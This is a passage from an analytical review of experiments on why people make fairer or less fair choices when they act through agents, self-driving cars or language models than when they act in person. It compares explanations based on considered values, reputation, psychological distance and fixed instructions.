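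Self-image might also explain the refusals in another way. Bénabou and Henkel describe an argument by Bénabou and Tirole that people turn down insultingly low offers because accepting one would be an admission of weakness or low worth. Someone who marks an offer of 2 tickets "accept" makes that admission in advance and in writing. This would explain why responders in the 2018 experiment were just as firm when they filled in the list without an agent. The effect would come from writing the answer down, and having a representative would add little. The same motive could explain the sellers who held out through an agent for a deal that never came. But that motive would be pride, which doesn't explain why people would offer a stranger more tickets.

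### How people judge a split made by a language model

If people hold agents to a higher standard, principals might instruct them more fairly to meet it. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou asked 2,658 people in Britain and the United States how socially appropriate various choices were. Participants earned a bonus if their response to a randomly selected question was the most common answer, which encouraged them to report what people in general think.

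In the first experiment, 1,153 Britons rated how appropriate each whole-pound split of £10 was in a dictator game, from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate). Half rated splits made by a person, and the other half rated the same splits made by a language model to which a person had delegated the task.

| Amount given to the recipient | Rating if a person chose it | Rating if a language model chose it |
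|---|---|---|
| £0 | −0.75 | −0.85 |
| £2 | −0.42 | −0.59 |
| £4 | 0.18 | −0.03 |
| £5 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| £6 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| £10 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

An equal split got the highest rating in both groups, but people rated the language model's splits lower at every amount up to £7. Above that, the differences were not significant.

For a principal who wants approval, the incentive to be fairer depends on how much giving more raises her rating, so a lower rating is not in itself a reason to give more. Giving £5 instead of £0 raises the rating by 1.53 points when a person makes the split and by 1.43 when a language model does, so she gains slightly less approval from fairness when she uses the model. She could avoid the lower rating by making the split herself.

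The one exception is a principal who only wants people to find the split acceptable, meaning a rating above zero. She can achieve that by giving £4 herself, but through a language model £4 falls just short, so she has to give £5. This would move some people from slightly unequal splits to equal ones, but it wouldn't affect those who planned to give £1 or £2.

Even this may overstate the effect, because the ratings are weak evidence of how people would judge the principal. In the scenario, the language model decided how to divide the money without instructions. Niszczota and Antoniou also explained an inappropriate choice as one that might make someone angry at the model. People might judge a principal who wrote "give £2" more harshly than one who left the choice to the model, or they might blame her less than if she had given the £2 herself, as they did with people who delegated to a human.

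In the second experiment, 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it was to refuse offers in an ultimatum game over $10. They found it more appropriate to refuse $6 or more from a language model than from a person. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that offering so much seems unfair to the person the model represents. A principal who wants approval therefore has little reason to have a model offer more than half. When a language model refused an offer on someone's behalf, people found this about as appropriate as a person's refusal. The ratings therefore give principals no reason to refuse more offers through an agent, although refusals are where de Melo's team found the largest gap.

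## The view that distance from consequences makes fairness cheap

On the distance view, a person who instructs an agent finds it easier to be fair because the reward tempts her less while she is choosing. She cares no more about the other player, or about how she looks, than she would if she were acting in person. She resembles someone who orders next week's groceries straight after dinner and chooses fruit over chocolate only because she isn't hungry, rather than because she values her health. If this view is right, her fair instruction reflects weak temptation and is poor evidence of deeper values.

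But an agent can distance the person who programs it from the other player as well as from the reward. Fairness should be easier if the reward feels remote, but she should care less about treating the other player fairly if that player feels remote too.

### Distance from the reward and from the other person

Suppose a player can keep 4 tickets or give them to a stranger. When acting for herself, she puts a weight of 1 on her own tickets and 0.9 on the stranger's. Keeping the tickets is worth 4 to her and giving them away is worth 3.6, so she keeps them. Using an agent might lower both weights. If the weight on her own tickets falls to 0.7 and the weight on the stranger's to 0.8, giving is worth 3.2 and keeping is worth 2.8, so she gives. She still keeps the tickets if those two weights are swapped, or if both weights fall by the same proportion. Distance therefore makes people more generous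 only if it lowers the weight they put on their own reward by a larger proportion than the weight they put on the other person's.

Most of the older research concerns distance from the other person. De Melo and colleagues cite studies in which people offered more to friends than to strangers and cooperated more with people who were physically close. They also cite work by Bazerman and colleagues on drug companies that sell through an intermediary when they want to raise a price sharply. This angers consumers less than if the company had raised the price itself.

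Another study they cite suggests how distance could instead favour fairness. Pronin, Olivola and Kennedy found that people treat their future selves much as they treat other people. If so, a principal who writes a generous instruction may treat the tickets she gives away almost as if they were someone else's, because her future self will go without them.

### A scale that may run backwards

In their 2018 experiment on refusals, de Melo and colleagues tried to measure how distant people felt from the other player. They averaged each person's answers to eight questions, rated from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"). They report that people who programmed an agent felt more distant (3.20) than people who responded directly (2.70), a difference of about half a standard deviation (p = .001). Since the people who programmed agents also refused more unfair offers, the researchers conclude that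 programming increased the concern for fairness despite the added distance.

A high score may not mean distance. Seven of the eight questions are about closeness, such as whether the participant could relate to the counterpart, become their close friend or accept them as a neighbour. Only one is about whether the counterpart would feel like a stranger. A high average would mean distance only if the researchers had reversed the answers to the other seven, and the paper does not mention this.

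The size of the scores makes the doubt more serious. If the researchers did reverse the answers, averages of 3.20 and 2.70 correspond to about 4.8 and 5.3 out of 7 for closeness, which is a lot of warmth toward an anonymous stranger whom the participants expected to meet at most once. If they did not, the averages show that people felt fairly distant from the stranger, as one would expect, and that those who programmed an agent felt slightly closer. The researchers may have reversed the answers without reporting it, but the result is too uncertain to be strong evidence.

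Even if the scale runs the way the researchers say, it does not show that people are fair in spite of distance. The participants were responders, who showed "fairness" by refusing offers of 2 or 3 tickets. De Melo and colleagues cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which people accepted unfair offers more readily from friends than from strangers. Feeling distant from someone should therefore make a responder more likely to refuse such offers, as happened here. Testing the claim would require checking whether people who feel more distant still give more away, but the team did not use the scale in its experiment on offers.

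The scale also doesn't explain why people offered less to agents than to humans. De Melo and colleagues attribute the lower offers to distance, but responders in the refusal experiment rated human counterparts (2.89) and agents (2.97) almost the same. Perhaps proposers would have rated them differently.

### The salience experiment

The best evidence that distance from the reward matters comes from the 2019 study of self-driving cars. Carne reports that in the second of its five experiments, programming made selfish short-term rewards stand out less in people's minds, which led them to cooperate more.

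The claim is that programming makes the reward less salient and that lower salience makes people cooperate more. Random assignment can establish the first part if researchers can measure salience. The second part is harder to establish, and psychologists often test it with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Suppose programming raises cooperation by 10 percentage points and lowers self-reported attention to the reward by 1 point on a scale. If, within each group, people who score 1 point lower on attention cooperate 6 percentage points more, the analysis attributes 6 of the 10 percentage points to salience.

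Such an estimate is valid only if attention drives cooperation. People who have just cooperated may say they hardly thought about the reward because that is how a cooperative person would answer. A more convincing test would change salience directly. For example, experimenters could show the payoff from selfishness in large type to people programming a car. If the distance view is right, these people should cooperate less, and the gap between them and people who drive the car themselves should shrink.

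The remarks that accompanied the study fit both this view and the view that instructing brings out considered values. In the USC Institute for Creative Technologies release, Gratch says that people who had to consider their decisions carefully seemed to put more weight on prosocial goals, and that people deciding from moment to moment become "more driven by self-interest". Giving more weight to prosocial goals is a different change from giving less weight to self-interest. Suppose someone values a good deed at 8 and the sacrifice it requires at 10. She will do it if its value to her rises above 10 or if the sacrifice comes to feel like less than 8, but only the first change means that she cares more.

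Facing the temptation more often can't by itself explain why drivers cooperate less than people who program a car. Suppose drivers turn on the air conditioning at one stop in ten, while one in ten people who program a car sets it to run at every stop. Both groups then leave it off at 90 percent of stops. For drivers to cooperate less on average, the temptation has to be stronger at each stop than it is on the programming screen.

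Two of the later experiments limit what "distance" can mean here. In the third, people could reprogram the car along the way, and those who programmed still cooperated more. If the reward had regained its full appeal at each stop, many of them should have switched the air conditioning on. Perhaps they thought less about the reward while changing a setting, or perhaps changing it wasn't worth the effort. In the fourth, people adjusted their programs in response to how the other players had behaved. They were paying attention to the game, so any effect of distance must be narrower than general inattention.

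### Thinking in the abstract

Psychologists have a broader theory of why distance might favour fairness. According to construal level theory, which Trope and Liberman set out in *Construal-Level Theory of Psychological Distance* (2010), people think about remote things in abstract terms and near things in concrete ones. For example, they may think of a holiday next year as a chance to rest, but think about packing when the holiday is tomorrow. Something can be remote in time, in space or socially, or because it is unlikely.

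The theory needs a further assumption to connect abstract thinking to fairness. Agerström and Björklund argued that people represent moral principles more abstractly than selfish motives, so principles should count for more when a dilemma is far off. De Melo and colleagues report that Agerström and Björklund's experiments supported this. People judged questionable behaviour more harshly when it lay in the distant future, and were more likely to commit to behaving morally then than in the near future. De Melo and colleagues also cite a social dilemma in which people who habitually think about future consequences cooperated more, although those people may differ from others in many ways besides how abstractly they think.

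*The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation* gives a similar reason to expect people to cooperate more when they program a car, namely that deciding early lets them think from a "macro perspective".

Direct tests of the moral prediction have had mixed results. Eyal, Liberman and Trope (2008), in *Judging Near and Distant Virtue and Vice*, found that people judged wrongs more harshly and good deeds more favourably when the acts were distant. Gong and Medin (2012), in *Construal Levels and Moral Judgment*, repeated and extended this work and found the opposite. Žeželj and Jokić (2014) then ran four larger replications. Distance in time had no systematic effect. Social distance had the effect Eyal and colleagues had reported, but prompting people to think abstractly had the reverse effect, as Gong and Medin had found.

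This is a problem for the account of agents, which needs abstract thinking to increase moral concern. These studies also measured judgements of other people's conduct, which required no sacrifice from the participants. Agerström and Björklund's second finding is closer to what principals do, but we would expect people to commit to behaving well in the distant future if they find it easier to promise fairness than to make the sacrifices it requires.

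The theory also doesn't specify which part of a situation is abstract. Thinking abstractly may lead someone dividing 20 tickets to think of equal shares, but someone selling phones to think of getting a good price. De Melo and colleagues cite studies in which negotiators who thought more abstractly reached deals that were better for both sides, but in their own experiment, sellers who trained agents reached agreement about half as often as sellers who bargained directly. This is not quite a fair test of the theory, because the scripted buyer made the same offers whatever the seller proposed, which gave abstract thinkers little chance to find a better trade.

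### Why a pledge is easier than a payment

People may act more fairly when they pay for it later, even if their moral views stay the same. Economists use the term present bias for giving immediate costs and benefits extra weight compared with all later ones. Suppose a woman gets a warm glow worth 8 when she decides to give to charity, and the gift costs her 10 when she pays it. She gives later costs only 0.7 times the weight of immediate ones. She would refuse to give if she had to pay at once, but she would agree if she could pay later, because the later payment counts as only 7 when she decides.

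| What she considers today | Warm glow | Cost as it feels today | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving now | 8 | 10 | −2 |
| Pledging now and paying next month | 8 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | +1 |

She refuses to give now but willingly pledges. Her concern for the charity is the same in both rows.

When the payment falls due, the glow has passed and she feels the full cost of 10. Revoking the pledge would spare her the payment but make her feel guilty. If that guilt is as bad as losing 8, she revokes. If asked a week earlier, she would have chosen not to cancel, because the payment still felt like 7 and the guilt would have come at once. Anyone whose guilt lies between 7 and 10 will keep the pledge until the day it falls due and then break it. Anyone whose guilt is above 10 will pay.

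She might even expect to revoke the pledge. Revoking it next month would cause her guilt worth 8, which feels like 5.6 today, so a pledge she expects to break is worth 8 − 5.6 = 2.4 to her, more than one she expects to keep. Presumably she would get less of a glow from a promise she expected to break. An agent that carries out the gift without asking her again would prevent her from revoking it, which is one reason Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe delegation as a commitment device.

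The example depends on when she feels the glow and how strong it is. If she feels it only when the charity gets the money, the pledge is worth 0.7 × 8 − 0.7 × 10 = −1.4, and she doesn't make it. The pledge also loses its advantage if promising feels one-eighth less good than giving, because the glow falls from 8 to 7, which is no more than the expected cost of 0.7 × 10.

### Giving now and giving later

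Experiments on delayed giving have produced conflicting results, in a way that fits this dependence on the glow. For *Give More Tomorrow* (2011), Anna Breman worked with a Swedish charity that asked its regular donors to raise their monthly gifts. It asked some to raise them immediately and others to commit to an increase starting two months later. The average increase was 32 percent larger in the second group.

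Andreoni and Serra-Garcia (2021), in *Time Inconsistent Charitable Giving*, also found that people were more willing to give if they could decide now and pay later. Their explanation, much like the example's, is that the pleasure of saying yes comes at the moment of decision. In *The Pledging Puzzle* (2021), they studied revocable pledges and found that people who were thanked for pledging were less likely to back out. In the example's terms, being thanked may raise the guilt of revoking above the cost of paying.

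In *Giving It Now or Later* (2009), Jaromír Kovářík found that, contrary to this view, people in a dictator game gave less the longer they had to wait for the money. Delay seems to have weakened their concern for the recipient more than their interest in their own share, as with the player who puts a weight of 0.8 on her own tickets and 0.7 on the stranger's.

The difference may depend on whether someone has asked for the money. A donor who agrees to a charity's request can immediately enjoy having agreed, while a dictator in a laboratory receives no request and may get any satisfaction from thinking about what the recipient will receive. This is a guess, since the experiments also differed in their participants, sums and causes. If it is right, a principal filling in an agent's settings is more like the dictator than the donor, and delay should make her less generous.

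### Both groups wait for the same lottery

In the agent experiments, however, the delay hardly differed between people who used an agent and people who acted directly. De Melo's participants all played for tickets in the same $30 lotteries, so giving away a ticket reduced both groups' chances of winning the same prize equally. If everyone gives that later prize a weight of 0.7, the good deed in the example is worth 8 − 7 = +1 to both groups, so both do it and there is no gap. The car experiments pose a similar problem for this view, because the drive was a simulation for everyone and nobody got a cooler car by acting directly.

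Present bias about payment therefore can't explain the gap. The distance view is left with its claim about salience, which is that the same prize, due at the same time, tempts someone who is acting more than someone who is writing instructions. If the prize has a weight of 0.9 for the person acting and 0.7 for the person writing instructions, the deed is worth −1 to the first and +1 to the second.

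The view that distance from consequences makes fairness easier fits the experiments on refusals fairly well. A responder who acts directly sees only the 2 tickets she can have by accepting, while one who instructs an agent sees them as one of 21 possible offers on a list. The reward should stand out much more in the first case, whether or not the list is for an agent. But the considered-values view and the contrast with better offers on the list explain the refusals equally well.

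The salience account fits the offers less well. Proposers in both groups chose a number from 0 to 20 with the same prize in mind, and it's hard to see why those who entered the number in an agent's settings would find their own tickets less vivid. The account therefore predicts little or no gap between the groups. The measured gap was small, so the ticket experiment doesn't contradict the account but gives it little support.

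### Hypothetical and real choices

A consequence can also be distant because it is unlikely. A responder who fills in the list answers 21 questions, but only one answer counts in each game. If she thinks an offer of 2 tickets has a one-in-twenty chance of being made, marking it "refuse" loses her a tenth of a ticket on average, compared with 2 tickets for someone who refuses the offer when it is in front of her. But she is equally unlikely to get the satisfaction of punishing a greedy proposer, so the low odds make refusing more attractive only if people enjoy taking a stand whether or not it counts. Grossman's dictator games, in which some choices would probably not count, suggest that the effect is small.

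People can behave very differently at the extreme, when a choice has no chance of counting. In *What We Say and What We Do*, FeldmanHall and colleagues (2012) asked people to choose between keeping money and giving it up to spare someone else electric shocks. People who faced this choice for real were much more selfish than people who only imagined it. The more detail the researchers added to the imagined version, including what the person stood to gain, the closer the answers came to real behaviour. This supports the distance view, since it suggests people overestimate their kindness partly because they aren't thinking about the money.

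In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018), participants could let five mice receive an electric shock or press a button to send it to a single mouse instead. The shocks were fake, but participants didn't know that. Sixteen percent declined to press the button, compared with 34 percent of people who answered a hypothetical version. Weak temptation can't explain the difference, because nobody gained anything by pressing or not pressing. Being remote from a decision may change how people weigh harm as well as how strongly money tempts them, though it isn't obvious which group behaved better.

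Neither study closely matches the agent experiments, in which instructions had real consequences. An offer programmed into an agent always took effect, and so did a car's settings. The comparison better fits a long list of instructions for situations that the principal doubts will ever come up, such as the agent being cheated.

### Lies told at a distance

The die-roll experiments are the hardest to reconcile with this view. People cheated more when they wrote rules for a machine than when they reported the rolls themselves, but they should have cheated less if writing instructions makes a reward less tempting.

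A defender of this view can answer that using the machine also distanced people from the lie. Only a few cents were at stake, so distance could do little to reduce temptation, while typing a false number just after seeing the true one may feel much worse than writing a rule about numbers that haven't come up yet. On this account, delegating makes principals fairer when the reward is their main reason not to be fair, and less honest when discomfort about lying is their main reason to be honest.

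This is plausible, but it lets the view explain a gap in either direction. The view becomes testable only if researchers measure the two kinds of distance separately, before they know how people behaved. An experiment could, for instance, keep the die-roll rules the same and raise the payment from one cent per point to a dollar. People who report for themselves would then be strongly tempted to cheat. If distance weakens that temptation, the extra money should increase cheating less among people who write rules than among those who report for themselves.

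## The view that fixed instructions change the game

Someone who plays a game over several rounds can respond to what the others do. She can stop contributing when a partner stops, punish a partner who took advantage of her, or gradually lose patience. Someone who plays through an agent can't do any of this until the agent has finished. Perhaps people who program agents have the same values as people who act directly, and find selfishness just as tempting, but have to choose their instructions knowing they can't react during the game.

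Suppose four players each choose, in ten rounds, whether to cooperate or defect (act selfishly). Three cooperate until someone defects, and the fourth always defects. If they act directly, the three cooperate in round one, see the fourth defect, and stop, so the group cooperates in 3 of its 40 choices. If each player instead has to fix their first move for all ten rounds, the three cooperate every time, and the group cooperates in 30 of 40 choices. The players look ten times as cooperative with fixed instructions, although they want exactly the same things in both cases.

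Their earnings also differ. These are the totals if the game is the four neighbours' common pot and each player gets 10 new coins every round.

| Coins after ten rounds | Acting directly | First move fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the three cooperators | 105 | 150 |
| The fourth player | 115 | 250 |

Fixing the moves makes the three cooperators better off even though the fourth exploits them in every round.

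The example depends on agents that can only repeat a first move. If the three could write down the rule they actually follow, their agents would stop cooperating in round two, and the group would be back to cooperating in 3 of 40 choices. Knowing that they can't stop might also make the three more cautious at the start. A lone cooperator loses 5 coins per round, so a direct player who misjudges the others loses 5 coins, while a player with fixed moves loses 50. If all three decided that the risk was too high, the group would cooperate in 0 of 40 choices, so fixed instructions can lower cooperation as well as raise it.

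### Commitment and betrayal

As a commitment device, an agent guards against temptation. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that it also limits reactions that come from betrayal aversion, people's special dislike of losing out because someone let them down.

Betrayal can make people act against their own interests. Suppose four players in a collective-risk dilemma start with 40 units each and have a 50 percent chance of losing whatever they have left if the group gives less than 80. Halfway through, each has given 10 units and has 30 left, and then one stops giving. The other three can still reach the target if they give about 13 more units each, which leaves them with about 17. If they also stop, they have an even chance of keeping 30, worth 15 on average. Covering for the freeloader leaves them slightly better off on average, but it also lets the freeloader keep 30, and many people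 would rather let the group fail than allow that. An agent instructed to keep giving will do so even after another player stops.

Using agents also gives a principal some assurance that the other players, like her, can't change their minds and drop out halfway. But she doesn't see their instructions before the game, so she isn't protected from a player who planned to freeload all along and chose an agent that never gives anything.

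### A second game that nobody expected

If agents help only because people can't change them, the benefit should shrink when people get a chance to revise their instructions. Terrucha and colleagues tested this with 460 people, who played the game just described in groups of four for real money. After ten rounds, the researchers surprised them with a second game with the same partners. Because nobody expected it, nobody could have behaved well in the first game to earn goodwill for the second.

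Some groups played directly, and others configured agents to play for them. Each person configuring an agent set its first contribution, its response to each average amount the others might give, and a level of the common account at which it would switch to a second set of responses. The researchers also limited some groups to giving 0, 2 or 4 units in each round and let others give any whole number from 0 to 4.

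With three choices, groups that used agents contributed significantly more in both games than groups that played directly. In the first game they put in 92 units on average, 12 more than they needed, which cost each player about 3 units (30 pence) for no benefit. In the second game they averaged almost exactly 80, while many of the groups that played directly fell well short of the target.

With five choices, groups that played directly and groups that used agents contributed about the same, but the direct groups reached the target 91 percent of the time in both games, compared with roughly half the time for groups with agents. Across both sets of choices, 37 of the 44 direct groups (84 percent) succeeded in the first game, compared with 42 of the 71 groups with agents (59 percent).

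This pattern fits fairly well with the view that fixed instructions change the game. People who can't react can't retaliate, which should help the group, but they also can't correct a shortfall, which should hurt it. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that retaliation mattered more with three choices because a selfish player who wanted to give less than 2 units had to give nothing, which provoked the others. With five choices, the same player could give 1 unit and cause less offence. Groups playing directly then had little to retaliate against and could still adjust. Many direct players gave more than 2 units per round early on and less later, which agents rarely did.

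This might also explain why agents did better in the team's 2022 experiment, which likewise allowed only three choices. Terrucha and colleagues think the higher risk of loss in that experiment may also have made people more emotional about selfish partners.

Two findings fit this view less well. The first is that nearly all principals told their agents to react to what the others did. Only 16 of the 284 people who configured agents (6 percent) had them give the same amount regardless. So very few principals resembled the players in the ten-round example, and those who wanted to retaliate could have told their agents to do it. In practice, most agents gave nearly constant amounts, partly because the others' average contribution stayed fairly steady and did not trigger a different response.

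Behavior after a failure is a second reason to doubt this view. Groups that played directly and failed the first game contributed less in the second than those that had succeeded, which looks like resentment. People whose agents had failed raised their contributions, although they were now free to retaliate by reprogramming them. If commitment alone had held them back, they should have become as spiteful as the direct players.

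The comparison is less reliable than it looks, because only seven direct groups failed the first game. Chance may also explain part of the increase among principals. Groups tend to fail when their members happen to choose low settings, and their next settings will usually be closer to the average regardless of how they feel about failing.

The conditions also differed in the information people had before the second game. Everyone could see how much each member had earned, but principals could also see how the others had configured their agents. A principal whose partner had contributed little could often see that the partner's agent would have given more in a different group. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that this might make people more forgiving, since the low contribution would look like a mistake instead of a betrayal. They also consider whether people who decide in advance are calmer.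 If the first suggestion is right, agents changed the game by revealing people's intentions rather than by committing them to their decisions. An experiment could separate the two explanations by hiding the settings from half the groups.

### Cars that people could reprogram

The experiments in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* are harder to explain with this view. Pacific Standard reports that participants who were allowed to reprogram their cars could do so at any time. They had nearly the same freedom as drivers to retaliate or give in to temptation, but they still cooperated more.

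A defender could answer that a principal who is allowed to change a program doesn't have to choose again at every stop. The old setting stays in place if the principal does nothing, whereas a driver makes a new choice about the air conditioning each time, even by doing nothing. The first program might therefore act as a soft commitment. *The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation* found that presets influenced people's final choices, which gives this some support. But a soft commitment only preserves people's initial choice and doesn't explain why they would choose a cooperative setting.

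Carne reports that principals in the fourth experiment adjusted their programs to the other players' behaviour, so they were also willing to react when they could. According to Pacific Standard, the gap between programming and driving appeared whether the others cooperated or competed.

The retaliation account predicts a different result, with a gap only when partners are selfish. Suppose drivers and principals both start by leaving the air conditioning off at 8 stops in 10. With selfish partners, drivers drop to 3 in 10 and principals only to 6, a gap of 3 stops in 10. With cooperative partners, neither group has anything to retaliate against, so there should be no gap. A similar gap in both cases suggests that drivers were already less cooperative before anyone provoked them. The experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the two gaps, but if there is any gap with cooperative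 partners, retaliation can't be the whole explanation.

### Games that end after one move

This view is even less able to explain the results of most of the bargaining experiments by de Melo and colleagues. A proposer offers a stranger some tickets before the stranger has done anything she could react to, and the game ends with the stranger's answer. Her plan takes only one move, so she can't abandon it partway through. The larger offers that people made through agents therefore can't have come from preventing later reactions.

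Responders refused more offers through an agent than when they acted themselves. This is evidence against the idea that agents make people cooperative by removing their chance to retaliate in anger. Refusing a low offer is the only retaliation the ultimatum game allows, so if that idea were right, responders should have refused fewer offers through an agent.

On a more strategic version of the argument, responders refuse low offers as a bargaining tactic. A responder who could prove that her agent would refuse anything below 8 tickets would get 8 from a selfish proposer, who would otherwise offer 1. But this works only if the proposer learns of the threshold before making the offer, and the responders had no way to announce it. The tactic also makes no sense in the impunity game, where the proposer keeps the same share whether or not the responder refuses.

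The view fits the six-round negotiation over mobile phones better. Sellers who bargained directly lowered their demands by more than three times as much as agents did, which could be the kind of drift that an agent prevents. But the sellers who trained agents could have programmed the same concessions. Drift therefore explains the difference only if people do not foresee how much they will give way under pressure, or if they foresee it and want to prevent it.

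### When a machine takes over part of the driving

The clearest evidence that automation can change behaviour by changing the game comes from experiments in which nobody wrote any instructions. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) had 300 people drive small robot cars over the internet. Two cars started at opposite ends of a single-lane road, and each driver earned up to $1.50 per round for reaching the other end quickly. A driver could give way by leaving the road, which cut the car's speed by 75 percent. If neither gave way, the cars collided. Each pair played ten rounds, so the fairest solution was to take turns.

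This is the game of chicken, another name for the snowdrift game. Suppose an unobstructed drive is worth 10 and giving way lowers a driver's payoff by 4. Some of the cars had autosteering, which swerved at the last moment to avoid a head-on crash. Suppose this automatic swerve lowers the payoff by only 3, because it comes late.

| Your payoff if the other driver goes straight | Manual driving | Autosteering |
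|---|---|---|
| You give way | 6 | 6 |
| You go straight | 0 | 7 |

With manual driving, even a selfish person gives way if she is sure the other driver won't. With autosteering, she loses 1 by giving way and the other driver gains 3 (10 instead of 7), so she will do it only if she values the other driver's gain at more than a third of her own. Someone who values it at a fifth gives way in a manual car but goes straight in an automatic one, even though her concern for the other driver is the same in both. In the automatic car, going straight is her best choice whatever the other driver does, although both would get 8 on average by taking turns.

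The results were close to what this reasoning predicts. Among pairs who could not exchange messages, one driver gave way to the other in 34.6 percent of rounds with manual driving and in 4.7 percent with autosteering. Autosteering reduced collisions but also ended turn-taking. When drivers could send "Go ahead" and "Thank you!", turn-taking rose from 5.3 to 24.7 percent of rounds with manual driving and stayed at zero with autosteering.

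Automatic braking had the opposite effect and made drivers more likely to give way. It stopped the car once, a short distance from the other, and left the driver to decide what to do next. One driver then gave way in 48.6 percent of rounds. Shirado and colleagues argue that braking supports people's decisions by giving them more time, while autosteering replaces those decisions. Without messages, however, automatic braking did not significantly increase turn-taking, so in many pairs the concessions were not returned.

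A third kind of car had both systems. It braked before swerving, so waiting for the automatic swerve gave a lower payoff than giving way. Without messages, people in these cars behaved much like people with automatic braking alone, so autosteering didn't stop people from giving way when going straight no longer gave a better payoff. But with messages, these drivers took turns in only 5.3 percent of rounds, compared with 32 percent for those with braking alone. The payoffs don't obviously explain this difference. In a supplementary experiment, the researchers switched autosteering off after five rounds, and its harmful effect on reciprocity persisted. The old payoffs had returned, but a habit of taking turns needs time to form, and these pairs had not formed one in the first half of the game.

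*Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with 240 people, compared the robot cars with virtual ones. Drivers with autosteering never took turns in either setting, with or without messages. The researchers also scored each driver's path by how much it benefited the driver and the other person. By this measure, autosteering raised purely self-interested driving from 19.4 to 66.6 percent. The score reflects the cars' paths rather than the drivers' motives, so someone whose values had not changed would also score as more selfish once going straight became safe.

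The drivers were not principals, since the researchers decided what the machine would do and the drivers stayed at the controls. So these experiments show that automation can change how people treat each other by altering their payoffs and timing, but not that this happens when people instruct agents. They also give no reason to expect the change to favour fairness, because people have one less reason to accommodate each other when a machine removes the danger of a clash.

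### How much the view explains

This view applies only to games with several rounds in which players can see what the others have done. Most of the experiments with the clearest gaps between how people instruct agents and how they act themselves lack one or the other of these features, so the view can explain at most part of the evidence. It is most convincing for groups that share a target, where it explains agents' failures as well as their successes.

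| Experiment | What a person acting directly could react to | How well the view explains the result |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket offers | Nothing | Not at all |
| Refusals of low offers | A single offer | Badly, because people retaliated more through agents |
| Negotiation over phones | Six rounds of poor offers | Partly, though principals could have programmed the same concessions |
| Self-driving cars | At most, the others' choices at earlier stops | Poorly, because the gap remained when people could reprogram and when partners cooperated |
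| Collective-risk dilemma, 2022 | Contributions in earlier rounds | Plausibly, though the higher success rate is itself uncertain |
| Collective-risk dilemma with a restart | Contributions in earlier rounds, then the result of the first game | Well for the direct groups that gave up and the agents that missed the target; poorly for principals who gave more after failing |
| Die rolls | Nothing, since no other player was involved | Not at all |
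| Driving assistance | The other car's approach and its behaviour in earlier rounds | Well for giving way, less well for turn-taking; drivers gave no instructions |

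## Where the four explanations predict different results

Each of the four explanations fits some of the experiments, but few researchers have set out to test one against another. Such a test would change one feature of the situation and measure the effect on the gap between how fairly people act through an agent and in person. In this table, "gap" means that people are fairer through an agent. Each cell gives a prediction and how existing results bear on it.

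| What changes | Considered values | Reputation and self-image | Distance from consequences | A changed game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full anonymity | Gap stays: supported by ticket offers | Gap closes unless self-image sustains it: contradicted for reputation, untested for self-image | Gap stays: supported by ticket offers | Gap stays: untested over several rounds |
| Others can read the instruction | Gap unchanged: contradicted by donation lists, untested with agents | Gap grows: supported by donation lists, untested with agents | Gap unchanged: contradicted by donation lists, untested with agents | Instructions get tougher if others read them before moving: untested |
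| Vague or explicit instructions | Exact rules are fairer: supported by die rolls | Exact rules are fairer: supported by die rolls | Vague goals are fairer because the reward is less vivid: contradicted by die rolls | No difference if the agent acts the same way: untested |
| A chance to revise just before payment | Few revise: supported by refusal thresholds, untested with agents | Few revise, especially if others would see it: untested | Many become more selfish: contradicted by reprogrammable cars, untested so close to payment | Gap closes: contradicted by reprogrammable cars |
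| No feedback for people acting directly | Gap stays: supported by ticket offers | Gap stays: supported by ticket offers | Gap stays: supported by ticket offers | Gap closes: contradicted by ticket offers, untested over several rounds |
| No agent at all | Deciding in advance is enough: supported by refusals among 300 people, contradicted among 8,000 | Gap shrinks: contradicted by refusals among 300 people, supported among 8,000 | A list is enough: supported by refusals among 300 people, contradicted among 8,000 | A binding plan is enough: untested over several rounds |
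| People see both choices and say which they stand by | The instruction: untested | Whichever looks better: untested | The instruction, until the money is within reach: untested | Both, each in its own situation: untested |

Some of these conclusions are weakly supported, because the ticket experiment was not fully anonymous and the donation lists come from the Bonn experiment on saving a life, in which nobody instructed an agent.

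The row on having no agent matters most for the considered-values view, but its two experiments, one by de Melo and colleagues and a much larger one from 2026, conflict. If the larger experiment is right, people must refuse more through an agent because of something about having one, which makes the reputation view more plausible again.

Nobody seems to have run the test in the last row. The nearest evidence is in *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021), the preprint of the Brussels study, where most people who had used an agent preferred to play for themselves next time. But that question was about who should be in control, and someone can dislike using an agent and still think it gave the right amount.

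### Explanations that fit the same results

The considered-values and distance explanations are the hardest pair to separate. Both predict that the gap persists when people are anonymous and get no feedback. Carne reports that programming makes selfish rewards less salient, but this fits both explanations, because thinking harder about a principle could also take attention away from the reward. Giving people a late chance to revise their choice, with the money in view, would be more informative. They should keep a preference based on considered values but abandon one that came only from distance.

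Considered values and private self-image are almost as hard to tell apart. A woman who tells her agent to offer 10 of 20 tickets may believe that equal shares are right, or she may want to be the kind of person who offers them. Both motives would still apply if she were anonymous, and either would give her a reason to keep to her instruction.

One possible test is to tell some people that the program will delete their settings immediately and never show them again. That should weaken self-signalling but not affect a considered preference. A reminder had no significant effect in the bracelet experiment, so deleting the settings may have only a small effect.

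The changed-game view is easier to isolate because it depends on whether people can react, but Terrucha and colleagues show that revisions can be hard to interpret. Between their two games, principals were more likely than direct players to switch to a different pattern of contributions (p = .013). Many of these principals had just watched their group miss the target and then raised their contributions, so they may have kept the same aim and changed how they pursued it, rather than rejected their earlier instructions. A revision is therefore better evidence about values in a game where the instruction cannot fail, such as a simple division of money.

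### Several causes at once

Different explanations could hold for different tasks or people, and several could combine in a single choice.

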